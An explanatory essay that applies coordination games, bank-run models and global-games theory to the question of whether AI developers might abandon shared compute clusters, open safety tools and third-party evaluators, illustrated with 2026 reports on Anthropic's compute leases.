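# Coordination failures in shared AI compute and oversight resources

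## What AI developers share, and what counts as a coordination failure

Companies that build advanced AI systems compete with one another, but they also rent computing capacity from the same few providers, run tests with software that others wrote, and let a small number of outside organisations examine their models. A shared resource is computing capacity, a safety tool or an oversight service that several organisations use and that depends on enough of them supporting it. The organisations that contribute to a shared resource are its members, and any member can leave.

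Members sometimes leave a shared resource for good reasons, for example because it costs too much or a better one is available. Economists use the term coordination failure for a different case, in which members leave even though all of them would have been better off if everyone had stayed, and no member could have fixed the problem by staying alone.

### Three kinds of shared resource

Computing capacity is the most expensive thing developers share. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents data-centre capacity from a subsidiary of SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the rival chatbot Grok. The agreements run to 2029 and could cost Anthropic up to $120.5 billion. But either side may cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports from Anthropic's stock-market filing. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said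 his company had wanted the short term and might need the capacity back if computing power became very scarce, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

Other leases are much harder to exit. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly rule out cancellation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Mint's *Explained* reports that the Amazon contract obliges Anthropic to spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 and to pay the difference if it uses less. A lease between one landlord and one tenant is only a marginal case of sharing. Capacity is fully shared when several members together pay a fixed cost that none would pay alone, as in a jointly funded cluster.

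Shared safety tools cost far less, and their users often have no contract. The UK government's AI Security Institute, for example, created Inspect, a program for running tests on language models, and publishes the code for anyone to use and extend. Such a tool stays useful only while people fix its faults, add tests and keep it working with new models. If a developer switches to private software, its engineers stop contributing to the shared tool, and it becomes harder for outsiders to compare the developer's results with everyone else's.

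Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or safety practices, are the scarcest of the three. One example is METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. It needs money, computing capacity and access to models, and only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model. All of these are oversight resources, meaning anything that people outside the team that builds an AI system use to check it.

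Several kinds of organisation can pull out, and what they can take away differs:

| | Computing capacity | Safety tools | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Rent, or their share of a pool | Engineers' time, common use of the tool | Fees, staff time, access to models |
| Cloud providers | The capacity itself | Hosting | Free or discounted computing |
| Funders | Capital for construction | Grants for maintenance | Grants for staff and research |
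| Governments | Permits, power, public clusters | Public staff who maintain the code | Budgets, legal powers, official access |

A public authority can cut off a resource without considering who else will stay. In July 2026, plaintiffs in a lawsuit asked a court to make SpaceX shut down the gas turbines that power its Colossus 2 data centre, arguing that the company ran them without the necessary permits. According to TMTPost's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险*, the lawsuit put part of Anthropic's capacity at risk. The headline refers to a shutdown order, but the article describes only a request for one.

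### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, jointly pay for a service that tests both their models. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to stay or to leave and rely on in-house tests. If both stay, the service works well and each gains 15 (the value of the tests minus their cost, in arbitrary units). If only one stays, it bears the fixed costs of a service too weak to be of much use and loses 10. A developer that leaves gets 5 from its own tests whatever the other does. The numbers are invented, and only their order and the gaps between them matter. The table lists A's payoff first.

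| | B stays | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A stays | 15, 15 | −10, 5 |
| A leaves | 5, −10 | 5, 5 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. Both developers staying is an equilibrium, because a developer that left alone would drop from 15 to 5. Both leaving is also an equilibrium, because a developer that returned alone would drop from 5 to −10. This second equilibrium is a coordination failure because each developer is worse off than if both had stayed.

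Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (Avramopoulos, 2016) describes it as a game in which the better option's payoff depends on what others choose and the inferior option's payoff does not. In that game, a coordination failure is the selection of the inferior equilibrium.

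Which equilibrium comes about depends on what each developer believes. Let *p* be the probability that A attaches to B's staying. Staying then pays A, on average,

15*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 25*p* − 10,

while leaving pays 5 for certain. Staying is worth it when 25*p* − 10 ≥ 5, that is, when *p* ≥ 0.6. This is A's belief threshold, the lowest probability that enough others stay at which staying is worth it. If A thinks B 55 percent likely to stay, A leaves, even though it expects B to stay and would like the service to survive. If B reasons the same way, both leave, and each finds its doubts about the other borne out.

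The 0.6 threshold depends on how much each of two mistakes loses. Leaving when the other stays yields 5 instead of 15, a loss of 10. Staying when the other leaves yields −10 instead of 5, a loss of 15. The threshold is the second loss divided by the sum of the two, 15/25, and it is above one half whenever the second loss is larger than the first.

In a symmetric two-player game, the risk-dominant choice is the one with the higher expected payoff for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to make either choice. Staying has an expected payoff of 2.5 and leaving has 5, so leaving is risk-dominant, even though both players do best when both stay. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten devised an equivalent test, which multiplies the two players' losses from abandoning an equilibrium alone and selects the equilibrium with the larger product. The product is 10 × 10 = 100 for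 both staying and 15 × 15 = 225 for both leaving.

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) applies that test to a stag hunt in which hunting together yields 2, foraging yields 1, and hunting alone yields −2, −6 or −10. The thresholds are 0.75, about 0.88 and about 0.92, respectively. The good equilibrium is the same in all three versions, but as the loss from hunting alone grows, a player needs to be more confident that the other will hunt.

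*Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) points out that stag hunts get harder to coordinate as the number of players grows. Suppose five developers fund the testing service, it fails if any one of them leaves, and each decides independently. A member that needs a 60 percent chance that the other four will all stay must then think each of them about 88 percent likely to stay, since 0.88⁴ is roughly 0.6.

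### Why two equilibria can exist

Staying in the joint service becomes more attractive when the other developer stays. Economists call such choices strategic complements. In *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, Cooper and John (1988) proved for a general class of symmetric games that several symmetric equilibria can exist only if the choices are strategic complements. If each player also benefits when the others do more, everyone prefers the equilibrium with more activity, but the group can get stuck in one with less. They also warn that complementarity is not sufficient for several equilibria, because each player must respond strongly enough to what the others do. The response is strong in the testing game, where staying yields 10 more than leaving if the other developer stays and 15 less if it leaves.

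Rented capacity may not have the same property. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, relays a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 Nvidia H200 chips. SpaceX was reportedly offering them to new tenants at around $5 per chip per hour, below a reported transaction price of $6.53. The article is weak evidence because it is second-hand and partly machine-written. But if a large tenant's departure frees capacity and lowers the price, renting becomes more attractive to everybody else. A run, which is a self-fulfilling withdrawal by many members in a short time, needs the opposite effect.

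### Rivalry and scarcity

The testing game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a developer that leaves while the other stays gets 20 instead of 5, perhaps because it releases its model early while its rival waits for test results. Leaving is now better whether the other stays (20 against 15) or leaves (5 against −10). Both developers leave and get 5 when they could have had 15, just as before, but there is no longer a belief threshold, because each would leave even if it were certain that the other would stay.

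*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) makes the same change gradually. In its stag hunt, mutual cooperation has a payoff of 3, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once the payoff for defecting against a cooperator also reaches 3. According to *Escaping the State of Nature*, players defect out of fear in a stag hunt and out of both fear and greed in a prisoner's dilemma.

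Writers on AI safety have not always distinguished the two. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, applies "coordination failure" to any clash between agents whose goals are potentially compatible. In one of his models, agents waste money by bidding against each other for a fixed resource, but the model does not require a second, better equilibrium that the bidders could reach by trusting each other.

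Which of the two games AI developers are playing may depend on how dangerous they think the technology is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simplified race between two developers, each of which is either always safe or always unsafe. If both are safe, they earn 59 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 121.6 multiplied by its chance of avoiding disaster, so a developer with a safe rival does better by being safe too once the risk of disaster passes about 0.515. Below that risk, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. Between 0.515 and 0.921, both being safe is also an equilibrium, and above 0.921 it is the only one.

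Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same three regions in a much richer model, where two firms choose from moment to moment how fast to develop. Racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low, restraint is the only equilibrium when it is high, and either can be an equilibrium in between. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a bleaker result, closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Each lab in that model bears only part of the hazard its speed creates, and one lab's restraint does not lead the others to slow down, because they still gain as much from speeding up.

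These models describe the speed of development, so they do not show that the same firms face a prisoner's dilemma over a joint testing service. Two developers could compete fiercely over release dates while each still wants a good evaluator, provided the other keeps paying for it.

Plain scarcity can be explained without reference to what developers believe about each other. Suppose the testing service has too few staff to serve two developers properly, so that each gets only 2 if both stay. Leaving gives a developer 5 whatever the other does, so both are right to leave. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, they are no worse off than if both had stayed. Anthropic's filing describes a shortage of this sort, with customers consistently wanting more than its available computing capacity could serve, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).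 Perfect trust among buyers would not produce more chips, though fear of a shortage can worsen it if firms hold on to capacity they do not need.

### How far the theory carries over

Cooper and John used coordination failure to explain unemployment. Avramopoulos was concerned with the social contract and the adoption of technical standards, and other economists have used the same structure to explain how frightened depositors can empty a sound bank. Formal work on AI has mostly been about races, and even that work is recent. Fudenberg and Koh note that several of the earlier papers on AI competition contained no formal model. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) maps AI risks onto six standard games, including the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, but this mapping does not measure what any real developer stands to gain or lose.

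So the claim that evaluators, safety tools or pooled clusters are vulnerable to self-fulfilling withdrawal is largely an inference, and it depends on the payoffs. For instance, the testing game assumes that leaving is worth 5 regardless of what the other developer does. A real developer that left while its rival stayed might look careless to customers and regulators, which would make leaving less valuable in that case and so lower the belief threshold. Or it might keep using results that its rival had paid for, which would make the game more like a prisoner's dilemma.

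### Three tests for a self-fulfilling withdrawal

Real withdrawals come without a payoff table. To call one self-fulfilling is to claim that members left because they expected others to leave, and that their leaving made the expectation true. The claim has to pass three tests:

1. **Viability:** the resource would have survived, and been worth its cost to the members, had they stayed.
2. **Motive:** the members left because they expected others to leave.
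3. **Assurance:** a credible assurance that the others would stay would have kept them in.

The viability test excludes the overstretched service, which gives each developer a payoff of 2. The motive test excludes departures with an outside cause, such as a security breach, a change in the law or a cheaper supplier. It can't exclude the prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that leaves for its own advantage may well expect its rival to leave too, but the assurance test can. In the original game, a developer that knows its partner will stay gets 15 by staying and 5 by leaving, so it stays. In a prisoner's dilemma, where it could get 20 by leaving, the same assurance gives it a reason to leave. The assurance has to be about what the others will do. A large enough payment would keep almost any member in, so it wouldn't show what that member expected.

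Accounts and capacity figures can often settle whether the shared resource was viable. Motive is harder to establish because a member that leaves out of rivalry has good reason to blame the others, so dated internal records are better evidence than public explanations. The assurance test usually concerns an assurance that nobody gave. The best evidence would be a case in which somebody did give one partway through a withdrawal and the departures stopped.

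On the published record, none of the SpaceX episodes qualifies as a coordination failure. Musk's remark about taking capacity back concerns scarcity and his own company's needs, and the turbine lawsuit concerns permits. If Anthropic is giving up the H200 cluster, the cluster was presumably viable, since SpaceX was looking for new tenants. But Anthropic had large amounts of capacity on order elsewhere and, according to IBTimes UK, had begun to lease chips directly. Either is reason enough for a tenant to leave, whatever it expects the other tenants to do.

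## How fear of others leaving can empty a sound shared resource

Economists have studied self-fulfilling withdrawal most closely in banks. The standard model, from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983), has a good and a bad equilibrium, like the testing game. It also explains why sensible people would set up an institution that fear can destroy.

### The Diamond–Dybvig model

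The model has three dates, numbered 0, 1 and 2. At date 0, each of many savers has one unit of money that they can invest in a long-term project. A unit left in the project until date 2 grows to *R*, which is more than 1. A saver who stops the project at date 1 gets back only the original unit.

At date 0, no saver knows when they will need their money. At date 1, each saver finds out whether they must spend at once or can wait until date 2, and there are some of each kind. Nobody else can observe which savers are which, so anyone could pretend to need the money early, and no insurer can sell cover against that need.

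A bank gets around this by pooling savings and letting each depositor decide when to withdraw. It pays those who withdraw at date 1 a little more than they put in, and those who wait share whatever the remaining investments earn. A cautious saver likes this bargain at date 0 because it trades part of the gain from waiting for a larger payment if they need the money early.

Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, works through a bank with 100 depositors who put in $1 each. The project doubles money by date 2, and 25 depositors will turn out to need cash at date 1. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws then. Paying 25 people costs it $32, and the other $68 grows to $136, which is $1.81 for each of the 75 who waited. More early withdrawals leave less for those who wait:

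| Withdrawals at date 1 | Each early withdrawer gets | Each depositor who waits gets |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1.28 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.28 | $1.63 |
| 56 | $1.28 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.28 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $1.28 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | $1.28 until the money runs out | nothing |

If the 75 patient depositors expect only the other 25 to withdraw, they wait, and the expectation comes true. If they expect 57 or more withdrawals, they all go to the bank, because $1.28 now is more than they would get by waiting. The bank pays in order of arrival and runs out of money after the 78th person, even though its investments were sound throughout.

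The run leaves depositors worse off than they would have been without a bank. They get $1 each on average, but some get $1.28 and others get nothing, whereas a saver who held the project directly would have been sure of at least $1. The bank could prevent runs by paying exactly $1 at date 1, but then savers could do just as well on their own. Banks are useful because they let people withdraw money at any time even though it is invested long term, and this also exposes banks to runs. Diamond and Dybvig show that people will still deposit if they think a run is unlikely enough, and that deposit insurance can remove the bad equilibrium.

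In their model, a run can start from almost anything that makes depositors expect one, such as a bad earnings report or a run at another bank. Diamond adds that nearly all depositors have to see the trigger and believe that others have seen it, because a few worried people cannot raise withdrawals from 25 to 57. A newspaper story can start a run even when many readers know the story is false, since they may expect everyone else to act on it.

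The same thing can happen to institutions that take no deposits. Diamond and Dybvig describe a firm that owns long-lived equipment and pays for it with short-term loans. Each lender may refuse to renew because it expects the others to refuse, even though the firm could repay everyone if they all renewed. By analogy, an evaluator that pays permanent staff from yearly grants and subscriptions is also at risk.

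### Five developers and one testing service

Suppose five developers can each pay a fee of 10 toward a testing service that costs 40 to run. Four fees cover the cost, so the service survives if at least four developers stay. Each member then gets test results worth 25, a net gain of 15. If fewer than four stay, the service closes, and those who paid get no results and no refund. A developer that leaves relies on its own tests, which are worth 5. These numbers are invented, like those of the two-developer game, and they give the same three payoffs.

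| | At least three of the other four stay | Fewer than three of the other four stay |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 25 − 10 = 15 | 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Leave | 5 | 5 |

All five staying is an equilibrium, because a developer that left alone would get 5 instead of 15. All five leaving is also an equilibrium, because a developer that paid alone would lose 10 instead of gaining 5. No other split is stable, because if four stay, the fifth does better by joining them, and if one, two or three stay, each of them does better by leaving.

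With the same payoffs as before, the belief threshold is still 0.6, but it now applies to the probability that at least three of the other four stay.

The spare member makes this threshold easier to reach. If the other four decide independently and each stays with probability *q*, the chance that at least three of them stay is 4*q*³ − 3*q*⁴. This reaches 0.6 when *q* is about 0.67, whereas a service that needs all five members requires a *q* of about 0.88. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because developers read the same news and may become afraid at the same time.

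A withdrawal that stops halfway does more damage than a complete one. The five developers gain 75 in total if all stay and 25 if all leave. If two leave and three stay, the group loses 20, because the three who stay pay their fees and get nothing in return.

The example leaves out the bank model's queue. In Diamond's bank, people at the front take money that would otherwise have gone to those behind them. A developer that leaves the testing service gets 5 whether it leaves first or last, so the only danger is that too few members would remain to cover the fixed cost. Paying in instalments would restore some of the incentive to leave early. If members paid 2.5 each quarter and the service closed at the end of the year, a developer that left after one quarter would lose 2.5, while one that stayed would lose 10.

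### How well the comparison with banks holds

AI developers differ from bank depositors in at least four ways that affect how likely a run is. The claims below about AI are inferences from the models and from the history of banking.

Diamond and Dybvig assume that depositors can store what they withdraw at no cost, which is why somebody who needs nothing until date 2 may still withdraw at date 1. Computing time can't be stored, so a developer that pulls its share out of a joint cluster and has no work to run on it wastes those hours. This makes a run on computing capacity less likely.

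The size of the effect depends on how much value is lost. If cash withdrawn from Diamond's bank lost half its value before date 2, a patient depositor would compare $0.64 with the payoff from waiting, and a run would start at 71 expected withdrawals instead of 57. If the cash became worthless, no patient depositor would ever run. But a developer can in effect store compute by holding on to the chips or a contract for future hours. Fees and grants for evaluators are ordinary money, so this loss of value would not discourage anyone from withdrawing them.

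A shared AI resource also has only a few members, each of them large. No single depositor matters in the bank model, whereas the testing service closes if two of its five developers leave, so a run is easier to complete. But a run is less likely to start, because the five developers can talk to each other and each knows that its own choice may decide the outcome.

Large members also tend to be well informed. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), a review of research, reports that most German banks lost deposits in the crisis of 1931, but that banks with deposits at other banks withdrew them almost exclusively from those that went on to fail. The Emigrant Industrial Savings Bank in New York survived a run by uninformed depositors in 1854 but had to suspend payments in 1857, when better-informed depositors started the run. The review also describes "sleepy" depositors, who leave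 their money in place and so keep even insolvent banks open for a time. A small group of AI companies with procurement departments probably includes few members this passive. A small expert membership should therefore make baseless runs rarer, but any that did start would be harder to survive.

Leaving a shared resource is often slow and visible. In Diamond's model, depositors all choose at once without seeing what the others do, whereas the leases between Anthropic and SpaceX require 90 days' notice. By comparison, Correia, Luck and Verner found in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026) that nearly all the bank failures that followed a run came within about a month. A long notice period makes a run less likely if somebody uses the time to find a replacement or reassure the remaining members.

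In principle, letting developers see each other's choices could prevent the run. Suppose the five developers decide one at a time, knowing the payoffs and all earlier choices. A developer that sees at least three others stay does best by staying too. Earlier developers can predict this, so all five stay.

Real members are less sure of one another, and a visible departure can make things worse. If one developer leaves, the other four must all stay. Each now has to think each of the other three is about 84 percent likely to stay, up from 67 percent, even though the service can still pay its bills. Everyone also sees the departure. According to Correia and colleagues, American national banks had on average a 0.4 percent chance of a run in any year, and a run on another bank in the same city raised that chance by about 3.5 percentage points the following year.

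The last difference is that departing staff and evaluators are hard to replace, and this makes a run more likely. Correia and colleagues show why with a simple model. A bank has cash *C* and loans *L*, and it owes its depositors *D*. Each unit of loans will eventually pay *θ*, so the bank is solvent if *θL* is at least *D* − *C*. If a run forces it to close, the loans lose a fraction *ρ* of their value, for example because an outsider is worse at collecting them than the banker who made them. A run can then destroy a solvent bank whenever

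(*D* − *C*)/*L* ≤ *θ* < (*D* − *C*)/((1 − *ρ*)*L*).

A bank with deposits of 90, cash of 10 and loans of 100 is solvent if *θ* is at least 0.8. If closure destroys a fifth of the loans' value, a self-fulfilling run is possible for any *θ* from 0.8 up to 1. If closure destroys half, the range extends to 1.6, which includes highly profitable banks.

An evaluator's main assets are a trained team and the working relationships that give it access to unreleased models. Little of either remains once the staff have taken other jobs, so *ρ* is probably high. In the five-developer example, the range has no upper limit because a closed service refunds nothing, so a developer that pays alone loses its 10 however good the tests would have been.

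Members who leave in a run may not return. In *Understanding Bank Runs*, Iyer and Puri (2012) studied individual depositors' records at a bank that was solvent when the run came, and found that those who ran did not come back. They also found that a relationship with the bank made depositors less likely to run, so an evaluator with long-standing clients has some protection.

### Panic or bad news

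On a rival view, depositors mostly run because they have learned that the bank is in trouble, and the run only brings forward a failure that was coming anyway. It can be hard to tell which view fits a particular case, such as the Bank of the United States, which failed in December 1930. Milton Friedman called it a "perfectly good bank" that a run had brought down. Later scholars, whose work Correia and colleagues summarise, found heavy lending on property in a falling market, loans to insiders and fraud. Bank examiners had known about the problems well before the failure.

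The wider record mostly supports the rival view. In *Failing Banks* (2025), Correia, Luck and Verner studied American bank failures from 1863 to 2024 and found them highly predictable from published accounts. Failures involving runs were also strongly related to weak finances. If panics regularly struck sound banks at random, failures should have been much harder to predict from the accounts.

Creditors' recoveries after a failure are a more direct test of solvency. Between 1865 and 1934, the assets of failed national banks covered 75 percent of their debts on average, and 72 percent where deposits had drained heavily just before failure. The closures themselves may have caused part of that shortfall. Correia and colleagues calculate that runs on solvent banks made up 8 percent of failures before deposit insurance if closure destroyed no value, and 22 percent if it destroyed a fifth of the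 bank's value. An earlier analysis by the same economists on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2024), likewise ruled out runs as a plausible cause in more than 80 percent of these failures.

Federal examiners at the time reached a similar conclusion. Of the more than 2,000 bank failures for which they gave a cause, mostly before 1929, they blamed a run or a shortage of cash for fewer than 20. The Great Depression may have been different, since more banks failed then than the banks' earlier accounts can explain.

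A bank can survive a run, so counting failures misses some runs. Correia and colleagues used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934. Runs were more common at weak banks, but strong banks had them too. A run raised the chance of failure by 59 percentage points among the weakest tenth of national banks and by about 10 among the strongest tenth.

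The newspapers also reported 53 runs on national banks that began with a mistake. The First National Bank of Minneapolis suffered a run after newspapers confused it with the First National Bank of Memphis, which had suspended payments. In Los Angeles in 1910, a crowd gathered at a bank to see a famous boxer deposit his money, and others mistook the crowd for a run. These 53 runs are the closest historical cases to the pure panic in the 1983 model. They raised the chance of failure by about 11 percentage points, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent.

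Sound banks do suffer panics, but they usually survive. That is only partly reassuring for AI, because banks had defences that an evaluator or a joint cluster may lack. They borrowed from other banks, raised money from their owners and had examiners confirm that they were solvent. In 28 percent of the runs that did not end in failure, the bank closed temporarily and then reopened. An evaluator that stopped work for two months might lose its staff. If closure destroys more than a fifth of an evaluator's value, the 22 percent figure understates how often a run could destroy a viable one.

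Panic and bad news can also work together. Suppose the five developers learn that the testing service has lost some of its best people and its results are now worth 20 to each member instead of 25. Each developer still gets 10 if they all stay, against 5 for leaving. But the belief threshold is 15 divided by the value of the results, so it rises from 0.6 to 0.75. At a value of 16 it would be about 0.94, and below 15 each developer does better to leave whatever the others do. Bad news can therefore set off a run on a service that is still worth keeping. Correia and colleagues report an estimate that, in the aftermath of the Greek debt crisis of 2014–2015, worsening finances drove two-thirds of withdrawals and the expected behaviour of other depositors drove the rest.

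Who leaves first is the most useful evidence of whether members are leaving a shared resource out of panic or because something is wrong with it. In *A Tale of Two Runs*, Iyer, Puri and Ryan (2016) studied a bank that had two runs, one when its risk of insolvency was low and one when it was high. The bank's staff and borrowers were less likely than other depositors to run in the low-risk episode, but more likely to in the high-risk one. If the developers that work most closely with an evaluator and see its accounts leave first, they have probably learned something bad about it. If they stay while members with less information leave, panic is the better explanation.

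Evidence about the order of departures has to come from the early days of a withdrawal. Once two of the five developers have given notice, a third does best to leave even if it knows the testing service is excellent, so its departure is not evidence about the quality of the tests.

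## How beliefs about other members decide the outcome

The testing service and the Diamond–Dybvig bank each have two equilibria, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one occurs. Goldstein and Pauzner (2005) point out in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* that the bank model gives no way to calculate the probability of a run, so it cannot be used to determine whether people are better off with banks than without them. A developer deciding whether to help set up a testing service would face the same problem.

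Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, trace the problem to two assumptions that theorists make for convenience. The first is that all players know exactly how good their situation is and know that the others know it too. The second is that each player is certain what the others will do in equilibrium. Under these assumptions, everyone's beliefs can switch together from "they will all stay" to "they will all leave" without any cause.

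### How doubt spreads from bad states to good ones

A global game is a coordination game in which each player sees the state of the world with a small private error. This error often leaves only one equilibrium. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) introduced the idea. In its best-known example, two players each decide whether to invest. Staying out pays 0. Investing pays *θ* if both invest and *θ* − 1 if only one does, where *θ* measures how good conditions are. If both players know *θ*, each invests when it is above 1 and stays out when it is below 0, whatever the other does. Between 0 and 1, both investing and both staying out are equilibria.

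Now suppose that each player sees only a private estimate of *θ*, equal to *θ* plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Before seeing it, each player considers every value of *θ* equally likely.

A player whose figure is below 0 stays out. A player who sees 0.1 would expect to earn 0.1 by investing if the other player were sure to invest. But there is a 24 percent chance that the other player saw a figure below 0 and will stay out, which would reduce the investor's payoff by 1. The expected payoff from investing is therefore at most 0.1 − 0.24 = −0.14, so this player stays out too. The same calculation rules out investing at any figure below about 0.15.

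Both players can work this out, so a player who sees 0.2 has to allow for a 36 percent chance that the other saw a figure below 0.15. That again makes the expected payoff of investing negative. The boundary moves up to about 0.25, then to 0.31, and keeps rising in smaller steps toward 0.5. The same reasoning applies from the other end. A player who sees more than 1 invests, which makes it worth investing above 0.85, then above 0.75, and so on down to 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the other player is equally likely to have seen a higher or a lower figure, and investing has an expected payoff of zero.

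A player who sees 0.4 is practically certain that *θ* is above 0 and that both players would gain by investing, but stays out because of what the other may fear. More accurate figures do not help. With errors a tenth as large, the first step reaches only 0.03 instead of 0.15, but more steps follow and they end at the same place.

Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in games with two players and two choices, players who reason this way make the risk-dominant choice as the errors shrink to nothing. In the testing game with two developers, leaving is risk-dominant, so the theory predicts that both leave a service that would have given each 15.

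### The five developers again

Let *V* be the value of a surviving service to each member. A member that stays gets *V* − 10 if at least three of the other four stay and −10 otherwise, while a member that leaves gets 5. Staying together is efficient when *V* is at least 15. Suppose each member makes its own estimate of *V*, with a small error, and stays if the estimate is above some cutoff.

A developer whose estimate falls exactly on the cutoff knows that the others will stay if their estimates are higher than its own. All five estimates come from the same process, and the developer can't tell from its own estimate how it ranks among the five. It therefore assigns a probability of one fifth to each possible number of other developers staying, from 0 to 4. Morris and Shin prove the equivalent result for any number of players.

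Three or four of the others therefore stay with probability 0.4. That is below the belief threshold of 0.6 that applies when *V* is 25, so all five developers leave and the service collapses. In general, the developer at the margin stays only if

0.4*V* − 10 ≥ 5,

which means that *V* must be at least 37.5. Between 15 and 37.5, the members abandon a service that all of them would be better off keeping.

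In the model, if *V* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100, the service closes for good reason 15 percent of the time, closes through a coordination failure 22.5 percent, and survives 62.5 percent.

The outcome depends heavily on how many members the service can lose and still cover its cost. In the figures below, the fee stays at 10 and the service costs just enough to need the stated number of fees.

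| Members needed, out of five | Chance that enough others stay, for a developer at the margin | Service survives from *V* = |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 75 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 18.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 15 |

A better fallback makes the service more fragile. If in-house tests were worth 10 instead of 5, the members would need a *V* of at least 50 to stay. At a *V* of 45, the improvement would hurt them, because they would all leave and get 10 each instead of staying and getting 35. Morris and Shin describe the same effect among lenders who hold collateral. More collateral protects a lender if the borrower fails, but it also makes lenders more willing to pull out, so the borrower fails more often. When collateral is low, adding some can reduce the value of the debt.

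These results assume that at very high values of *V* the service would survive with only one member, so staying is best whatever the others do. Without that assumption, there is no value of *V* at which members can be sure the others will stay, and everyone leaving remains an equilibrium at every value. One fee of 10 cannot pay for a service that costs 40, so somebody else would have to cover the rest, perhaps a foundation that would never let such a valuable evaluator close. Goldstein and Pauzner make a similar suggestion for banks, where an outside investor might buy any bank with excellent prospects. They add that this is less plausible when every source of money has already run out. An AI downturn that hit all the evaluators' funders together would raise the same difficulty. They also argue that, even without the assumption, the most reasonable of the several equilibria is the one their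 model selects.

### Panics that follow bad news

Goldstein and Pauzner apply the method to the Diamond–Dybvig bank. Depositors receive slightly different private information about the bank's investments, and a run occurs if and only if those investments are worse than a certain cutoff. Most of these runs are still panics, because the depositors would have waited if they had expected the others to wait. The state of the investments determines what depositors expect each other to do, and those expectations determine whether they run.

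This weakens the argument that American bank failures were too predictable to have been caused by random panics. In a global game, panics happen at banks that are weak but still worth saving, so someone with access to their accounts could predict many of these panics. This doesn't affect the evidence against panics from creditors' low recoveries.

In the model, the more a bank offers to people who withdraw early, the wider the range of conditions in which it suffers a run. If it offers only what its investments would fetch on immediate sale, runs happen only when the bank should close. Goldstein and Pauzner find that a bank should usually offer more than that and accept some panics, but less than it would offer if panics were impossible. By analogy, an evaluator that lets clients cancel at any time gains clients but runs a higher risk of losing them all at once.

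Morris and Shin used global games in 1998 to explain attacks on fixed exchange rates, in which speculators sell a currency if they expect enough others to sell it. In their model, a central bank with larger reserves faces fewer attacks. When the errors in speculators' private information are very small, the reserves prevent attacks entirely by changing what speculators expect of one another, not because the bank spends them.

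### Public news

Everyone in these examples relies on private information. A newspaper report that an evaluator has lost its best staff is public, so each developer that reads it learns about the evaluator and knows that the other developers have probably read it too.

Morris and Shin add public news to the investment game. Both players see a forecast *y* of conditions, with an error whose standard deviation is *τ*, and each also sees a private figure, with an error whose standard deviation is *σ*. Each player invests if their best estimate of *θ*, which combines the two, is above a cutoff *κ*. The cutoff solves

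*κ* = Φ(√*γ* (*κ* − *y*)), where *γ* = (*σ*²/*τ*⁴) × (*σ*² + *τ*²)/(*σ*² + 2*τ*²),

and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

Suppose *τ* is 0.1 and *σ* is 0.03, so the private figures are much more accurate than the public forecast. True conditions are 0.6, both private figures are exactly right, and the forecast is 0.4. Each player combines their private figure with the forecast and estimates *θ* at about 0.58. They would have invested without the forecast, because the cutoff would have been 0.5, but the forecast raises the cutoff to about 0.82, so neither invests. A forecast of 0.6 would have lowered the cutoff to about 0.18.

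The forecast changes what the players expect of each other but barely changes their opinion of conditions. A player whose private figure is well above the forecast expects the other player's figure to be closer to the forecast, and knows that the other is making the same calculation. When the forecast is 0.5 and a player is just willing to invest, the player's private figure must rise by about 0.07 to offset a fall of 0.01 in the forecast. A rise of 0.0009 would be enough if only the information about *θ* mattered. Morris and Shin call the forecast's extra influence the publicity multiplier.

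Sufficiently accurate public news brings back multiple equilibria, the problem that global games were meant to solve. The equation for the cutoff always has a single solution if *γ* is no more than 2π. Above that, some forecasts leave several equilibria. With a *τ* of 0.1, *σ* must be below about 0.034 to guarantee a single equilibrium. If the forecast becomes twice as accurate, *σ* must be below about 0.009, so private information has to become about four times as accurate to keep that guarantee. The economist Christian Hellwig did a related analysis of the currency model.

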